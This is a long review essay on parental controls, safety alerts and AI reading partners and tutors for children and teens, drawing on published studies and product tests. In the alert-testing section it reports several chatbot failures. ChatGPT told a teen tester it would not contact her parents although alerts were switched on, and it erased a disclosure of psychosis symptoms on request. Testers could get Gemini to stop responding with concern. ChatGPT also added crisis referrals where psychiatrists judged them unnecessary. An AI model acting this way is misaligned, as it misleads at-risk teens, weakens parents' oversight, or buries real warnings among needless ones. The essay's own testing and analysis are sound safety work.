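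The comparison is rough because the 5% is seven posts, some of the parents were writing about small children, and the language model that did the coding agreed only moderately with human coders on this benefit. But the gap is large, and it fits the researchers' argument that parents notice long hours and sexual messages but not venting.

A transcript may mislead a parent who skims it, because they may notice a sexual joke but miss twenty messages about eating lunch alone. Berkane and colleagues cite research in which parents treated a single mention of suicide or flirting as high risk, while experts looked for patterns over time. A list of topics could work better than a transcript, because seeing "Relationships" four weeks in a row would alert parents to a use of the AI they might otherwise miss.

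The researchers instead want parents to ask teenagers how they use these systems and what they get from them, and they argue against closer monitoring. Parents in the study often deleted or blocked an app soon after discovering it. A parent who doesn't know that a chatbot is a teenager's main comfort can't judge whether removing it would do more harm than good.

Driscoll and colleagues interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18 and showed each up to 12 invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot. Twenty wanted an alert when something worrying came up, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries. Only one wanted to be present throughout. Their preferences depended more on the child's age and personality than on the exchange. Parents of younger children more often wanted transcripts, while parents of older ones tended to prefer alerts. Some said that safety should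 come before privacy.

For these parents, control meant influencing the chatbot's replies as well as receiving reports. Nineteen wanted the chatbot to correct the child's thinking, for example by explaining why a request was a problem, and 17 wanted it to ask what the child meant or to offer emotional support. Sixteen wanted it to send the child to a parent or another source of help, and 14 wanted it to refuse or to cut parts of the reply.

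The exchanges probably raised the demand for monitoring. The researchers chose exchanges that had divided an earlier group of parents, including one in which a child asked how to start a fire in the bedroom unnoticed. A parent who has just read that is likely to want to see everything. Of the 21 parents whose child had used a chatbot, only 11 had ever monitored or adjusted that use. The study also interviewed no children, so it can't show how much monitoring they would accept.

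### One week of Lena's, four ways

Suppose Lena practises algebra with a chatbot for half an hour on four evenings. On Thursday she also spends 20 minutes telling it about a quarrel with her friend Sofia, who left her out of a birthday trip. She says she can't tell her father because he would phone Sofia's mother. She also mentions that Sofia's parents are splitting up, which Sofia told her in confidence.

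| Report | What her father sees | What he learns | What Lena may stop typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time total | 2 hours 20 minutes, or 20 minutes a day | Her use is moderate | Probably nothing |
| Topic list | Academics; Relationships, with sub-topics from friendships to self-identity | She asked about people as well as schoolwork | Questions under headings that would start an awkward talk |
| Summary | "Practised equations on four evenings and often lost minus signs. Talked once about being left out by a friend." | Where she needs help with algebra, and that she is upset | Anything she wouldn't want him to raise at dinner |
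| Transcript | Every message | All of the above, Sofia's secret, and what Lena thinks of how he handles things | Quarrels, other people's secrets and complaints about him |

The last column is a guess based on the research on disclosure and the complaints about monitoring apps. Nobody has measured how teens change what they type under each kind of report.

For the algebra, more detail is better. Lena's father can learn about the minus signs from the summary, and the transcript would also let him see whether the chatbot taught her or just supplied answers. Lena has little reason to hide any of it. The opposite is true of the quarrel. He can't learn about it from the time total, and the topic list gives him just enough to ask how things are with her friends. If he reads the transcript, he learns the whole story, including why she didn't bring it to him, and he may well phone Sofia's mother.

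A transcript also exposes Sofia, who never agreed to be included in any report. Time totals and topic lists don't have this problem. A summary avoids it only if the company instructs its software to leave out information about other people.

The example suggests showing parents more detail about schoolwork than about personal talk. A tutor could show them full transcripts of exercises and only a heading for anything else. Some messages are hard to sort, because a girl who types "I can't do this, I'm useless, no wonder Sofia hates me" is doing algebra and confiding at once. Software will sometimes misclassify such a message, and the safer error is to treat it as personal, because Lena's father can always ask to see her algebra, but her privacy can't be restored once he has read something she meant to keep from him.

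### Telling the child, and showing less with age

Meta lets teens see the same topic list as their parents. That is a good minimum, but a company could go further by showing Lena, next to the text box, what her father will see. She can then decide what to write, and he doesn't have to pretend he hasn't read it. A secret report would give him more information for a while, but once she discovered it, she would have reason to distrust both him and the chatbot, and to move her personal conversations to an app he has never heard of.

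The notice also has to be accurate about the limits of the teen's privacy. Messages that Lena's father can't read are still on the company's servers, and a company that sends safety alerts can't promise complete secrecy. A teen who learns this only when an alert goes out is likely to feel tricked.

Driscoll and colleagues propose making privacy the default and letting parents request more access for a stated purpose and a limited time. If Lena's father had a scare and wanted to read her transcripts for two weeks, Lena would see the request and his reason, and his access would end automatically. Such access should cover only new messages, because she wrote the old ones when she had been promised privacy.

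Parents should also see less detail as children grow up. Transcripts are reasonable for a primary school tutor, since young children often work with a parent nearby and much of the content is exercises. From 13 to 15, time totals and topics give parents something to ask about without exposing the conversations. At 16 and 17, a time total may be enough, with the teen choosing whether to share more. This follows the preferences of the parents in Driscoll's study, but a sample of 24 is too small to establish the ages, and teenagers might set them lower.

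### Homes where a report is dangerous

Some children have good reason to fear what a parent might learn. A gay teenager may live with parents who would throw him out, and a girl may be asking a chatbot whether what her stepfather does to her is normal. The company can't tell these homes from Lena's. In Berkane and colleagues' sample, one teenager wrote that they had no family to confide in. Another realized through talking to an AI that what had seemed like bullying was sexual assault. Automatically sending transcripts to parents could have put such a conversation in front of the wrong person.

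Even topic lists carry some risk. Meta's broad headings give teens some privacy, since "self-identity" appears whenever a teen asks about any kind of relationship. But "spirituality", whose sub-topics include alternative faiths, might prompt an interrogation in a strict religious home. Meta also lists a topic when Meta AI declined to answer, so a teen may get no help from the chatbot and still have to explain the question to a parent.

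Letting teens end the link doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI notifies the parent when a teen unlinks, which is sensible in most families but dangerous in a few. On Character.AI, the teen starts the sharing, but a parent has to confirm before it stops, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. A teenager who is afraid of a parent would need that parent's permission to stop sharing.

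Companies can reduce the danger by making the less revealing report the default and by leaving a few subjects, such as abuse at home and sexuality, out of every report. Some loving parents would miss something they would have handled well. The omissions also have to be the same for everyone and not marked in the report, because a violent father who saw "one topic hidden" would know there was something to find.

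## Alerting parents when a child may be in danger

A company can more easily defend keeping a teen's conversations private from her parents if it alerts them in emergencies. These safety alerts usually don't reveal what the teen wrote. For an alert to be useful, the company has to notice the danger, judge whether it is real, reach the parent in time and explain enough for the parent to act.

### From Lena's message to her father's phone

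Suppose Lena, a teenager whose ChatGPT account is linked to her father's, tells ChatGPT that she has been thinking about suicide. Software checks conversations for signs that a teen may harm herself. If it flags Lena's, a team that OpenAI describes as small and specially trained reviews the case. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, they contact her father by email, text message and push notification, unless he has opted out.

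According to OpenAI's help page, the alert may briefly describe the type of concern and link to support. It doesn't include what Lena wrote, and OpenAI's support staff can't give him a transcript. The page advises him to ask about her immediate safety, listen without judgment, and help her contact someone she trusts, a professional or a crisis line. If he thinks she faces an immediate threat, he should call emergency services.

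Reviewers also look for signs of disordered eating in ordinary chats, but not in OpenAI's Work and Codex tools. OpenAI also notifies parents if it deactivates a teen's account over conversations about violence.

Meta began sending similar alerts about teens' conversations with its own chatbot in July 2026. A dedicated AI system looks for references to self-harm, including subtle ones, and a person reviews every chat it flags (Meta, *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, 2026). Meta sends the alert even when the teen's intent is ambiguous, accepting that some alerts will be unnecessary. The alert omits the teen's exact message and includes expert advice on raising the subject (The Next Web, 2026). Only parents who supervise a teen on Instagram get these alerts. Instagram also alerts these parents when a teen repeatedly searches for terms associated with suicide or self-harm, under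 a plan reported in February (Ortutay, 2026).

Google's April 2026 update to Gemini was aimed at the user rather than the parent. *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot* (Tolomia, 2026) describes a one-touch link to a hotline that appears when a conversation suggests a crisis. *Google quietly updates Gemini’s crisis response as lawsuits mount* (Health Tech World, 2026) adds that the card stays on screen for the rest of the conversation and offers a call, a chat or a text. The card works without a linked parent, but the teen has to contact the hotline.

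### What the testers' parent accounts received

Common Sense Media tested what triggers a ChatGPT alert by creating more than a dozen new free accounts for four fictional teens aged 13 to 17, two in a suicide or self-harm crisis and two with eating disorders. Testers linked every account to a parent's before chatting. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures. No parent account received an alert, although OpenAI's target is to send one within an hour.

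OpenAI's explanation is that alerts can go out only after the parent's and teen's accounts have been linked for about three hours. It has since added the delay to its help page, which describes it as up to a few hours. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less than three hours, so the lack of alerts from them is not evidence about detection. Others had been linked for longer, and the institute stands by its interpretation, but its note doesn't give the number of accounts in either group. The delay is itself a weakness, because a parent may link the accounts in response to something that seems wrong that evening.

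Four alerts did arrive during wider testing that ran for weeks. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, testers sent 990 prompts from a linked account registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of these warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline. OpenAI sent two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another such account and received two more alerts, each within an hour of testing on its topic. Neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and OpenAI sent no more while the testers went on writing about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

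The Tech Times UK headline, two alerts across 450 prompts, makes the system sound worse than this result shows. All 450 prompts came from one invented child, whose parent needed a handful of alerts at most, and a prompt that calls for a hotline number doesn't always call for a message to a parent. The new accounts are stronger evidence against the system, because one alert for each would have been enough.

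The institute infers that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a disclosure is. If so, a teen who has used ChatGPT only for homework would be no better protected in her first crisis than on a new account. But the results also fit other explanations. The accounts that produced no alerts were free as well as new, while the wider testing that produced alerts before the launch used paid accounts. Reviewers who saw the same few stories on several accounts may also have recognised a test. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what triggers an alert and how long delivery takes, as the institute recommends.

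### What the chatbot replies in the meantime

Lena reads the chatbot's reply before her father receives any alert, and a teen without a linked parent gets only the reply. Common Sense Media scored ChatGPT's replies to 201 mental health prompts that its psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis resource. The testers sent the prompts from linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| What the reply included | Before the teen mode | After |
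|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| At least one question | Nearly all | 13% |

More replies urged telling an adult, and for many 13-year-olds that is the best advice. But a hotline is the one source of help a teen can reach at midnight without waking or confiding in anyone at home. Hotline mentions fell from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm prompts, and from 63% to 3% on depression prompts. Replies about eating disorders never named one in either round. (A change in the underlying model could also explain these shifts.)

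In 27 of 30 replies about ADHD, ChatGPT also offered crisis resources that the psychiatrists considered unnecessary. A teen who keeps getting such referrals may stop reading them before one is needed.

Losing the questions may matter more than losing the hotline numbers. Clinicians ask whether a teen is safe right now, or has taken anything, to tell a passing thought from an emergency. Lena's answers to such questions would also give OpenAI's reviewers more information when they decide whether to wake her father.

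The clinicians who scored the replies thought much of the content was sound. In one sequence, ChatGPT refused to help a 13-year-old hide signs of an eating disorder and repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. But two other replies undermined the alerts. On a linked account with alerts switched on, ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents. In another chat, a tester described symptoms of psychosis, then said it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it and tell nobody. ChatGPT deleted the disclosures from its memory, although it still recommended speaking to an adult. The institute wants OpenAI to treat such a request as a warning sign.

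Teens often hint at a crisis rather than state it. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) tested the versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI available that autumn. The chatbots often answered clear, single statements appropriately but missed warning signs spread over several messages, and their safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer. Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* found that Gemini responded adequately to connected symptoms only when testers stated them explicitly, and that testers could get it to stop responding with concern. These tests covered the chatbots' replies, not alerts, but software that screens conversations for alerts faces the same difficulty.

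### Why most alerts could be false

Acute crises are rare, so even accurate software can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 1,000,000 teens have linked accounts, 1,000 of them are at acute risk, and the software detects 80% of those. The number of false alarms then depends on the share of the other 999,000 teens it flags by mistake.

| | 1% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
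| Teens at risk whose parents get an alert | 800 | 800 |
| Teens at risk whom the software misses | 200 | 200 |
| Needless alerts | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 7% | 44% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, an alert means there is a 7% chance that the child is in acute danger. Detecting every child in danger would raise that only to 9%, because false alarms would still outnumber true ones ten to one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 44%.

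These figures are illustrative, but a crisis rate of one in 1,000 is not far from a real estimate. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports OpenAI's calculation that about 0.15% of its weekly users, including adults, have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning.

Human review is meant to remove false alarms before parents see them. Suppose that reviewers dismiss 95% of the false flags in the 1% case, along with 5% of the true ones. Parents would then get 760 true alerts and about 500 false ones, so 60% would be right, but 40 more teens would be missed. Assessing all 10,790 flags at ten minutes each would take about 1,800 hours, or 45 people working full time if the flags all arrive in one week. A small team can keep up only if few families have linked accounts or if the software flags only the clearest cases. Such strict software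 might explain some of the missing alerts in the tests.

Whether 9,990 needless alerts are too many depends on how much harm each one does compared with a missed crisis. At that rate, a company sends about 12 needless alerts for every true one. If a true alert always helped, sending them all would be justified as long as missing a crisis is more than 12 times as bad as frightening a family for nothing. Most parents would put the ratio far higher, since a missed crisis can end in a death. OpenAI and Meta both say they would rather send a needless alert than stay silent.

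False alarms also make true ones less useful. A father who has rushed upstairs twice for nothing may not hurry the third time. A teen whose parents took her phone away after an alert about a short story she was writing may unlink her account, and her friends may do the same when they hear about it. If the teens most at risk are the most likely to unlink, the company will detect fewer than 80% of crises, no matter how good its software is.

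### One remark or a pattern

Parents and professionals disagree about how much should happen before a parent is alerted. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight American parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology about excerpts from real conversations donated by young Character.AI users. Parents tended to react to single remarks, while the experts looked at how often a subject recurred, how long the teen stayed on it and whether it was getting worse.

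Parents and experts wanted different alerts. Many parents wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters as well as crises, and one wanted an alert for "even the most minor conversation". Experts would generally alert parents only in a crisis and otherwise refer the teen to a hotline or a professional, because teens who feel watched stop confiding. The experts disagreed about how to handle mentions of suicide. One thought any mention should go to a parent, as it would in counselling. Another would respond to a fleeting mention with a hotline number and notify the parents if a pattern formed.

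The study is too small to show how common these views are, and it didn't interview any teens. But neither group's reasoning justifies waiting to collect weeks of history after a teen makes an explicit disclosure. The experts cared about patterns mainly because they didn't want parents to be alerted every time a teen had a sad evening, but they did want someone to act when a teen described suicidal plans.

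Yu and colleagues suggest that software should use both approaches. It could flag an explicit statement at once, even on an account that is ten minutes old, and flag weaker signs, such as a remark about feeling like a burden, only when they recur or intensify.

### When the parent is the danger

One of the invented teens on the silent accounts lived with an abusive father, and her mother was dead. If the alert had worked as OpenAI describes, it would have gone to the parent who linked the account, who could only have been her father. OpenAI's help page doesn't describe an exception for such a teen or another adult to contact.

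ChatGPT already lets adults choose who receives an alert about them. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a user can nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a brief notice, and OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour. OpenAI tells contacts to check in, listen and help the person find support, but not to act as counsellors.

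A teen version could ask Lena to name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, when she and her father link their accounts. If every family had to do this, naming someone would not imply an accusation. Reviewers could then write to that person instead of her father if a conversation suggested that he was the threat.

Warning the teen first is harder to copy. It would let Lena go to her father herself, or explain that she is afraid of him, but it would also give her time to unlink the accounts and stop the alert. If she unlinks them while an alert is under review, the alert should therefore still go to one of the two adults.

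Emergency services can help when no safe adult answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working out when to contact them, for example if it detects an imminent threat to life and can't reach a parent. Meta is building a similar ability for Meta AI, and last year it made more than 19,000 such referrals over posts on its platforms. Sending police to a home is much more drastic than emailing a parent, so a company should be surer of the danger before doing it. Abuse without immediate danger calls for child-protection services or a helpline instead.

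### A message a parent can use

An alert that leaves out the time of the conversation is hard to act on. If the alert that came three days late gave no time, a parent could not have known whether the crisis had passed or worsened unnoticed.

Participants in Yu's study wanted alerts to include context and guidance rather than a transcript. Parents asked for a short overview of the conversation and why it was a concern, and some participants suggested adding a severity level or how often the problem had recurred. An alert to Lena's father could include all of this in a few lines.

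| Part of the alert | Example | What it helps her father do |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "Tonight at 11:40 p.m." | Decide whether to go to her now or talk in the morning |
| Concern and severity | "Lena wrote about suicide. A trained reviewer considers this urgent." | Tell an emergency from a low mood |
| Pattern | "We have not seen this from her before." | Judge whether it is new |
| What Lena knows | "We have told her that we are contacting you." | Raise it without pretending he came up by chance |
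| Next step | "Go to her now. Ask whether she is safe, and listen before you give advice." | Act without first working out what to do |

The last row should also include a crisis line the father can call himself and an instruction to call emergency services if she is in immediate danger.

At 11:40 p.m. the father may be asleep with his phone on silent and not see an email until breakfast. When Common Sense Media tested mental health apps made for teens, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. A general chatbot has far more users, but its maker could reserve phone calls for the most urgent cases. If the alert included a button for the father to confirm he had read it, reviewers would know whether to try the second adult.

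Reviewers should also write to the parent again if the danger continues, because the parent could easily take silence after the first alert as a sign that the child is getting better.

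## Involving parents in the conversation, or standing in for them

Safety alerts involve parents only when something has gone wrong. A product could also involve them day to day, by giving them a reason to sit down with the child or something to ask about at dinner, or it could do some of the talking itself when no parent is free. Researchers have tried both approaches with families, with some success. But most of the children were under 8 and were listening to stories or watching educational videos, so these studies are weak evidence about how either approach would work for a 14-year-old revising with ChatGPT.

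### What an adult adds

Taylor, Sala and colleagues (2024), in *Does adult-child co-use during digital media use improve children's learning*, pooled 17 experiments with 1,288 children aged 6 or under. Each experiment compared children who used a digital medium with an adult's help to children who did not, then tested what they had learned. Children with an adult learned slightly more, by an average of 0.20 standard deviations after the researchers removed five outlying results, and about 0.15 after they adjusted for journals' preference for positive findings. At 0.15, about 56 of every 100 children with an adult would score above the average child without one, compared with 50 if the adult made no difference.

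The researchers also tested whether an adult helps more under some conditions, comparing older and younger children, videos and apps, parents and researchers, and adults who followed a script and adults who acted naturally. None of these made a reliable difference, but the analysis could easily have missed one, since 13 of the 17 studies used pre-recorded video and only one used a touchscreen app. With outliers included, adults seemed to help on tests made for the study (0.35) but not on standardised tests (−0.09), which would fit children learning what is in a video without improving their general skills. The pattern weakened when the outliers were removed, so it is only a possible concern.

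An adult's presence seems to matter less than what the adult does. Researchers often call co-use "joint media engagement", and a review cited by Taylor and colleagues found that it included parents who explained the content, parents who helped only when asked, and parents who pushed the child's hand away. In *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children's Science Learning from Television Shows*, Xu, He and colleagues describe an experiment in which Strouse and colleagues trained parents to talk with preschoolers during word-learning videos. Children learned most when parents asked questions and corrected wrong answers. They learned less when parents asked the same questions but gave only general responses, and least when parents didn't talk about the video at all.

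These results don't contradict Collier and colleagues' less favourable average for co-viewing, which didn't include learning among its outcomes.

### How rarely families share an AI

In a 2015 American study that Taylor and colleagues cite, 89% of parents of children up to age 8 said they watched television with their children at least some of the time, and about 64% said the same of using touchscreens. A phone or tablet is harder to share because one person has to hold it.

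The figures for AI are much lower, though they measure different things. Co-use appeared in 3% of the parents' Reddit posts about AI companions, and only one of the parents Driscoll and colleagues interviewed wanted to be present throughout. Co-use was common in the ChatGPT interviews, but Zhang and colleagues had chosen those families because they shared an account.

*Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 53 studies of families learning with large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Forty-four centred on the relationship between parent and child, though some of those involved only the parent. One centred on a grandparent and grandchild, and none on siblings. Twenty-nine covered children aged 5 to 8, and only eight covered teens aged 15 to 18. In many of these studies, researchers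 arranged for the family to use the software, so the counts don't show how often families learn this way on their own.

### Designs that bring a parent in

A product can offer a joint session for parent and child, give the parent a question to ask, or let the child choose to share a result. The table shows how each might work when Lena revises for her history test.

| Design | How it could work | Tests with families |
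|---|---|---|
| Shared session | Lena and her father compete in a quiz that the chatbot runs on one screen | Reading and storytelling tools, mainly for young children |
| Question for the parent | Before dinner, he gets a suggestion to ask her why Germans resented the Treaty of Versailles | An e-book, a reading robot and other tools, mainly with young children |
| Choice to share | After the quiz, Lena can send him her score or an answer she is proud of | None of the designs in this section |

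Shared sessions have had the most attention. Luo and colleagues describe ContextQ and StoryPal, which generate questions for a parent and child to discuss while reading. In a ten-day trial, another system, Culture Link, made composite images that prompted refugee families to tell their own stories about home. Several of the other activities lasted only one session, so it's unclear whether families would still be doing them a month later. Studies of such tools also often report opinions rather than learning. For example, *Characterizing LLM-Empowered Personalized Story-Reading and Interaction for Children* (2025) presents what children, parents and education experts thought of StoryMate, a story-reading tool.

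Giving parents questions to ask has better support. *Exploring Chinese middle-class parents' challenges and coping strategies of dialogic reading* describes an American study of 32 parents and their children, in which an e-book character called Ramone showed parents how to ask questions about the story. These parents talked significantly more than parents in the control groups and drew out more activity related to the story. Luo and colleagues report changes in turn-taking when a system called AACessTalk suggested prompts to parents of minimally verbal children.

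A robot can have a similar effect. *Social robots as conversational catalysts* (2025) reports on 71 parent–child pairs who had six reading sessions with a robot. In one group the robot only listened, and in two others it joined in. Parents and children had better conversations with each other when the robot took part. Parents who were not native English speakers gained more from a robot that changed its strategy, while native speakers did better with one that kept the same strategy.

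Such prompts could also replace some expensive parent training. Leech, Lin and colleagues built a conversational agent to encourage parents and preschoolers to talk about more than what is on the page. Clinicians and researchers can coach parents in person to do this, but many parents don't have the time.

These studies did not test prompts sent to parents of teenagers. A teenager may well answer "fine" when her father asks a question suspiciously soon after she closes the app. A prompt about the Treaty of Versailles would probably do little damage if it came from her school syllabus, but one based on what she had typed would amount to a report on her activity, and she should know about it in advance. Letting her choose what to share with her father avoids this problem. It also fits the Swedish finding that parents know most about teenagers who volunteer information, but it will help least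 in families where the teenager volunteers nothing.

### When software asks the questions

In dialogic reading, an adult stops during a story to ask the child questions and responds to the answers. The education researcher Ying Xu and her colleagues tested whether a smart speaker could do the same. The speaker read a picture book aloud and asked nine open questions during the story. Software turned each answer into text, sorted it into a category such as correct or incorrect, and played a reply that the researchers had written for that category, rather than generating a new one as ChatGPT does.

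Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Same benefits, different communication patterns*, randomly assigned 90 children aged 3 to 6 to hear a story from an adult who asked no questions, an adult who asked questions, or a smart speaker that asked questions. On a 22-point comprehension test, children averaged 9.6 with the adult who asked no questions, 11.9 with the adult who asked questions, and 11.7 with the smart speaker.

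The near tie is weaker evidence than it looks. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the children, the adult's group was ahead by 0.20 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. With groups this size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from slightly in the speaker's favour to more than half a standard deviation in the adult's.

Children also spoke more intelligibly to the speaker, but gave the adult longer, more varied and more relevant answers. The gap was widest on questions that required them to infer or summarise, where they used an average of 7.8 words with the adult and 5.8 with the speaker.

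Xu, Aubele and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement*, report on 117 children, including a group who heard the speaker read without asking questions. Questions raised comprehension by 0.51 standard deviations, and the researchers found no clear difference between human and speaker. The study almost certainly covers the same children as the 2021 paper plus 27 more, since three of its four groups have the same sizes and vocabulary scores, so it does not independently confirm the earlier findings.

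In both papers, the human partner was a trained researcher who followed the speaker's script. A parent could do better, for instance by mentioning the vase the child broke last week, but a tired parent might read straight through without asking anything.

For the television study, Xu and colleagues worked with the American children's broadcaster PBS KIDS on *Elinor Wonders Why*, a cartoon about science. They assigned 246 children aged 4 to 7, nearly all Hispanic, to watch two 11-minute episodes in one of three versions. In the AI version, Elinor asked about ten questions per episode and responded to what the child said. For example, if a child couldn't say why a cardboard car had become faster, she listed the changes to the car and asked which one had worked. In the scripted version, she asked the same questions, paused and gave a stock reply. The broadcast version had no questions.

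Children who saw the AI version scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on a science test than those who saw the broadcast version, and 0.16 higher than those who saw the scripted one. The scripted version beat the broadcast version by 0.17, so about half the benefit came from asking questions, even without listening to the answers. The AI version's advantage over the scripted one was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers put back four children with unusually low scores. But children who got real replies became more likely to answer as the episode went on, while those who got stock replies did not.

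Other researchers have since compared software with people in different settings. Cheng, Yin and colleagues, in *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, studied 148 children from less resourced families in Beijing. *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* (2025) reports a trial of an agent that ran on a large language model, with 67 children learning English as a foreign language. It is the only one of these experiments to compare the software with the children's own parents. *Examining Children's Scientific Misconceptions from an Educational Video*, a conference poster from April 2026, compares two groups of children who watched the Elinor episode about snakes shedding their skin, one that talked to the AI character and one that talked to a human.

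| Study | Ages | Children | Result against no questions | Result against a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, smart speaker | 3–6 | 117 | Comprehension 0.51 standard deviations higher with questions from either partner | No clear difference from a researcher |
| Xu and colleagues, television | 4–7 | 246 | Science score 0.32 standard deviations higher | Not tested |
| Cheng and colleagues, chatbot | About 6 | 148 | Better comprehension and word learning | Similar support |
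| *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading*, e-book | 5–8 | 67 | Not tested | Better comprehension than with parents, similar vocabulary and retelling |
| *Examining Children's Scientific Misconceptions from an Educational Video*, television | 4–7 | 124 | Fewer misconceptions | Fewest misconceptions with AI |

The agent's advantage over parents in the e-book trial lasted into a delayed test. But the researchers had designed the agent to ask good questions, while the parents shared the book in the ordinary way, perhaps in a language they spoke less well than their own. Children were more attentive with the agent but showed more emotion and talked more about the story with their parents.

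Some of the children who most need help may also not benefit. According to the Beijing paper's title, the chatbot improved comprehension for children who already had stronger language skills. The American smart-speaker study found no clear sign of this pattern, but its groups were small.

### Parts of a parent's job

Together, these experiments are good evidence that software can do parts of active mediation: prompt a young child to think, explain something the child has misunderstood, and check whether the explanation worked. That is reason enough for makers of reading apps or science videos for this age group to add questions and responsive feedback.

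The results don't transfer easily to other products. In Xu's studies, people had chosen the story, written the questions and approved the replies, whereas a general chatbot generates the story, questions and replies itself. The researchers mostly tested children right after the activity, and only on that story or episode. They measured comprehension, so the trials can't show that talking with software protects a child from frightening or harmful content, which is the purpose of much of parents' active mediation.

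The experiments also didn't test whether software can pass on a family's values. In one invented exchange that Driscoll and colleagues showed parents, a child asked a chatbot, "Can I climb on the roof to see the stars better?" The reply looked helpful but undermined a parent's approach to safety. One family may climb up together while another forbids it, and the parents in the study wanted a chatbot to respect such differences and support their role as moral guides. A company could let parents enter house rules, but a child who hears a rule from a chatbot may not come to share the reason behind it.

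There is also no good evidence that software can notice distress that builds up over weeks. The reading sessions lasted only 15 to 20 minutes, and in Common Sense Media's tests, general chatbots often missed warning signs spread over several messages. Lena's father can also notice things that never come up in the chat, such as an untouched dinner or a friend who has stopped coming round.

A child is also not accountable to software in the way she is to a parent. If a child stayed silent, Elinor encouraged her, explained the point and moved on. That is sensible in a cartoon, but it let children ignore the question without consequence. When six children left their seats during the episodes, the adult in the corner of the room asked them to sit down again. Lena can tell a chatbot that she has finished her essay and close the app, but her father can ask to see the essay.

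### Whether a good stand-in pushes parents out

Parents may read less to their children if a reading companion works well. Suppose a father reads to his five-year-old son, Max, three evenings a week, and the family buys a smart speaker that reads stories and asks questions about them. If the speaker reads on the other four evenings, Max gains four conversations about stories each week. But if his father is relieved and lets it read on all seven, Max loses three conversations with him.

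A comprehension test might not detect this loss. If questions work about equally well whoever asks them, Max would score about the same in both cases. But he would lose what was stronger with people in the experiments, such as longer answers to harder questions and more shared emotion. His father would also lose three chances a week to hear what is on Max's mind.

None of the experiments with stand-ins can show which of these outcomes is more likely, because the researchers decided who read to each child. The studies of Ramone and the reading robot found that technology can increase talk between parents and children, but both designs needed a parent in the room, so the studies are evidence that displacement is avoidable but not that a product for a child alone avoids it. In *It's Not a Replacement*, Ho, Hubbard and Mutlu (2024) also designed for parents who stay involved, and studied how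 they could share home teaching with a robot.

Luo and colleagues' review found that language models changed the work of family learning, but parents still had to decide how to use the software's output and judge its quality, for example by checking that a story suited the child. The review doesn't establish whether parents ended up with more or less work, and it found little evidence on long-term use.

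Whether software should stand in for a parent probably depends on what it replaces. A parent who works nights, or who struggles to read in the language of the child's school, may not read to the child at bedtime. In such a home, the better comparison is with having no reading partner, and the software did well in that comparison. In a home where a parent already reads and talks with the child every evening, the software can add less and could displace some of that time together.

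A company could measure displacement by giving the product to a random half of the families who sign up and asking both halves every few weeks how often a parent had read with the child. To reduce the risk, the app could ask at the start whether an adult is there. If so, it would give the adult the questions to ask, and if not, it would ask them itself. Luo and colleagues describe a robot, SET-PAiREd, that already lets parents adjust how involved they are.

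## Designing a tutor that teaches instead of answering

The makers of a story-reading app choose which questions a five-year-old hears, but a 14-year-old using an AI tutor for algebra homework asks the questions herself. When she is tired, she may only want the answer. The main risk is that she hands in correct homework but learns less than she would have with a textbook.

### Better practice, worse exams

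Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked through practice problems and sat an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

The researchers varied only what students could use during practice. Some classes had their textbooks and notes. Others had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4, much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had the same window with a hidden prompt that contained the correct solutions, common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. In the table, each chatbot group's score is the textbook classes' average plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

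| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Chatbot limited to hints | 65% | 32% |

Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the textbook classes on practice problems but 17% worse on the exam. A chatbot that gave hints prevented nearly all of the drop in exam scores, but its students did no better on the exam than those who had only a textbook. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against handing out answers and weaker evidence for hints.

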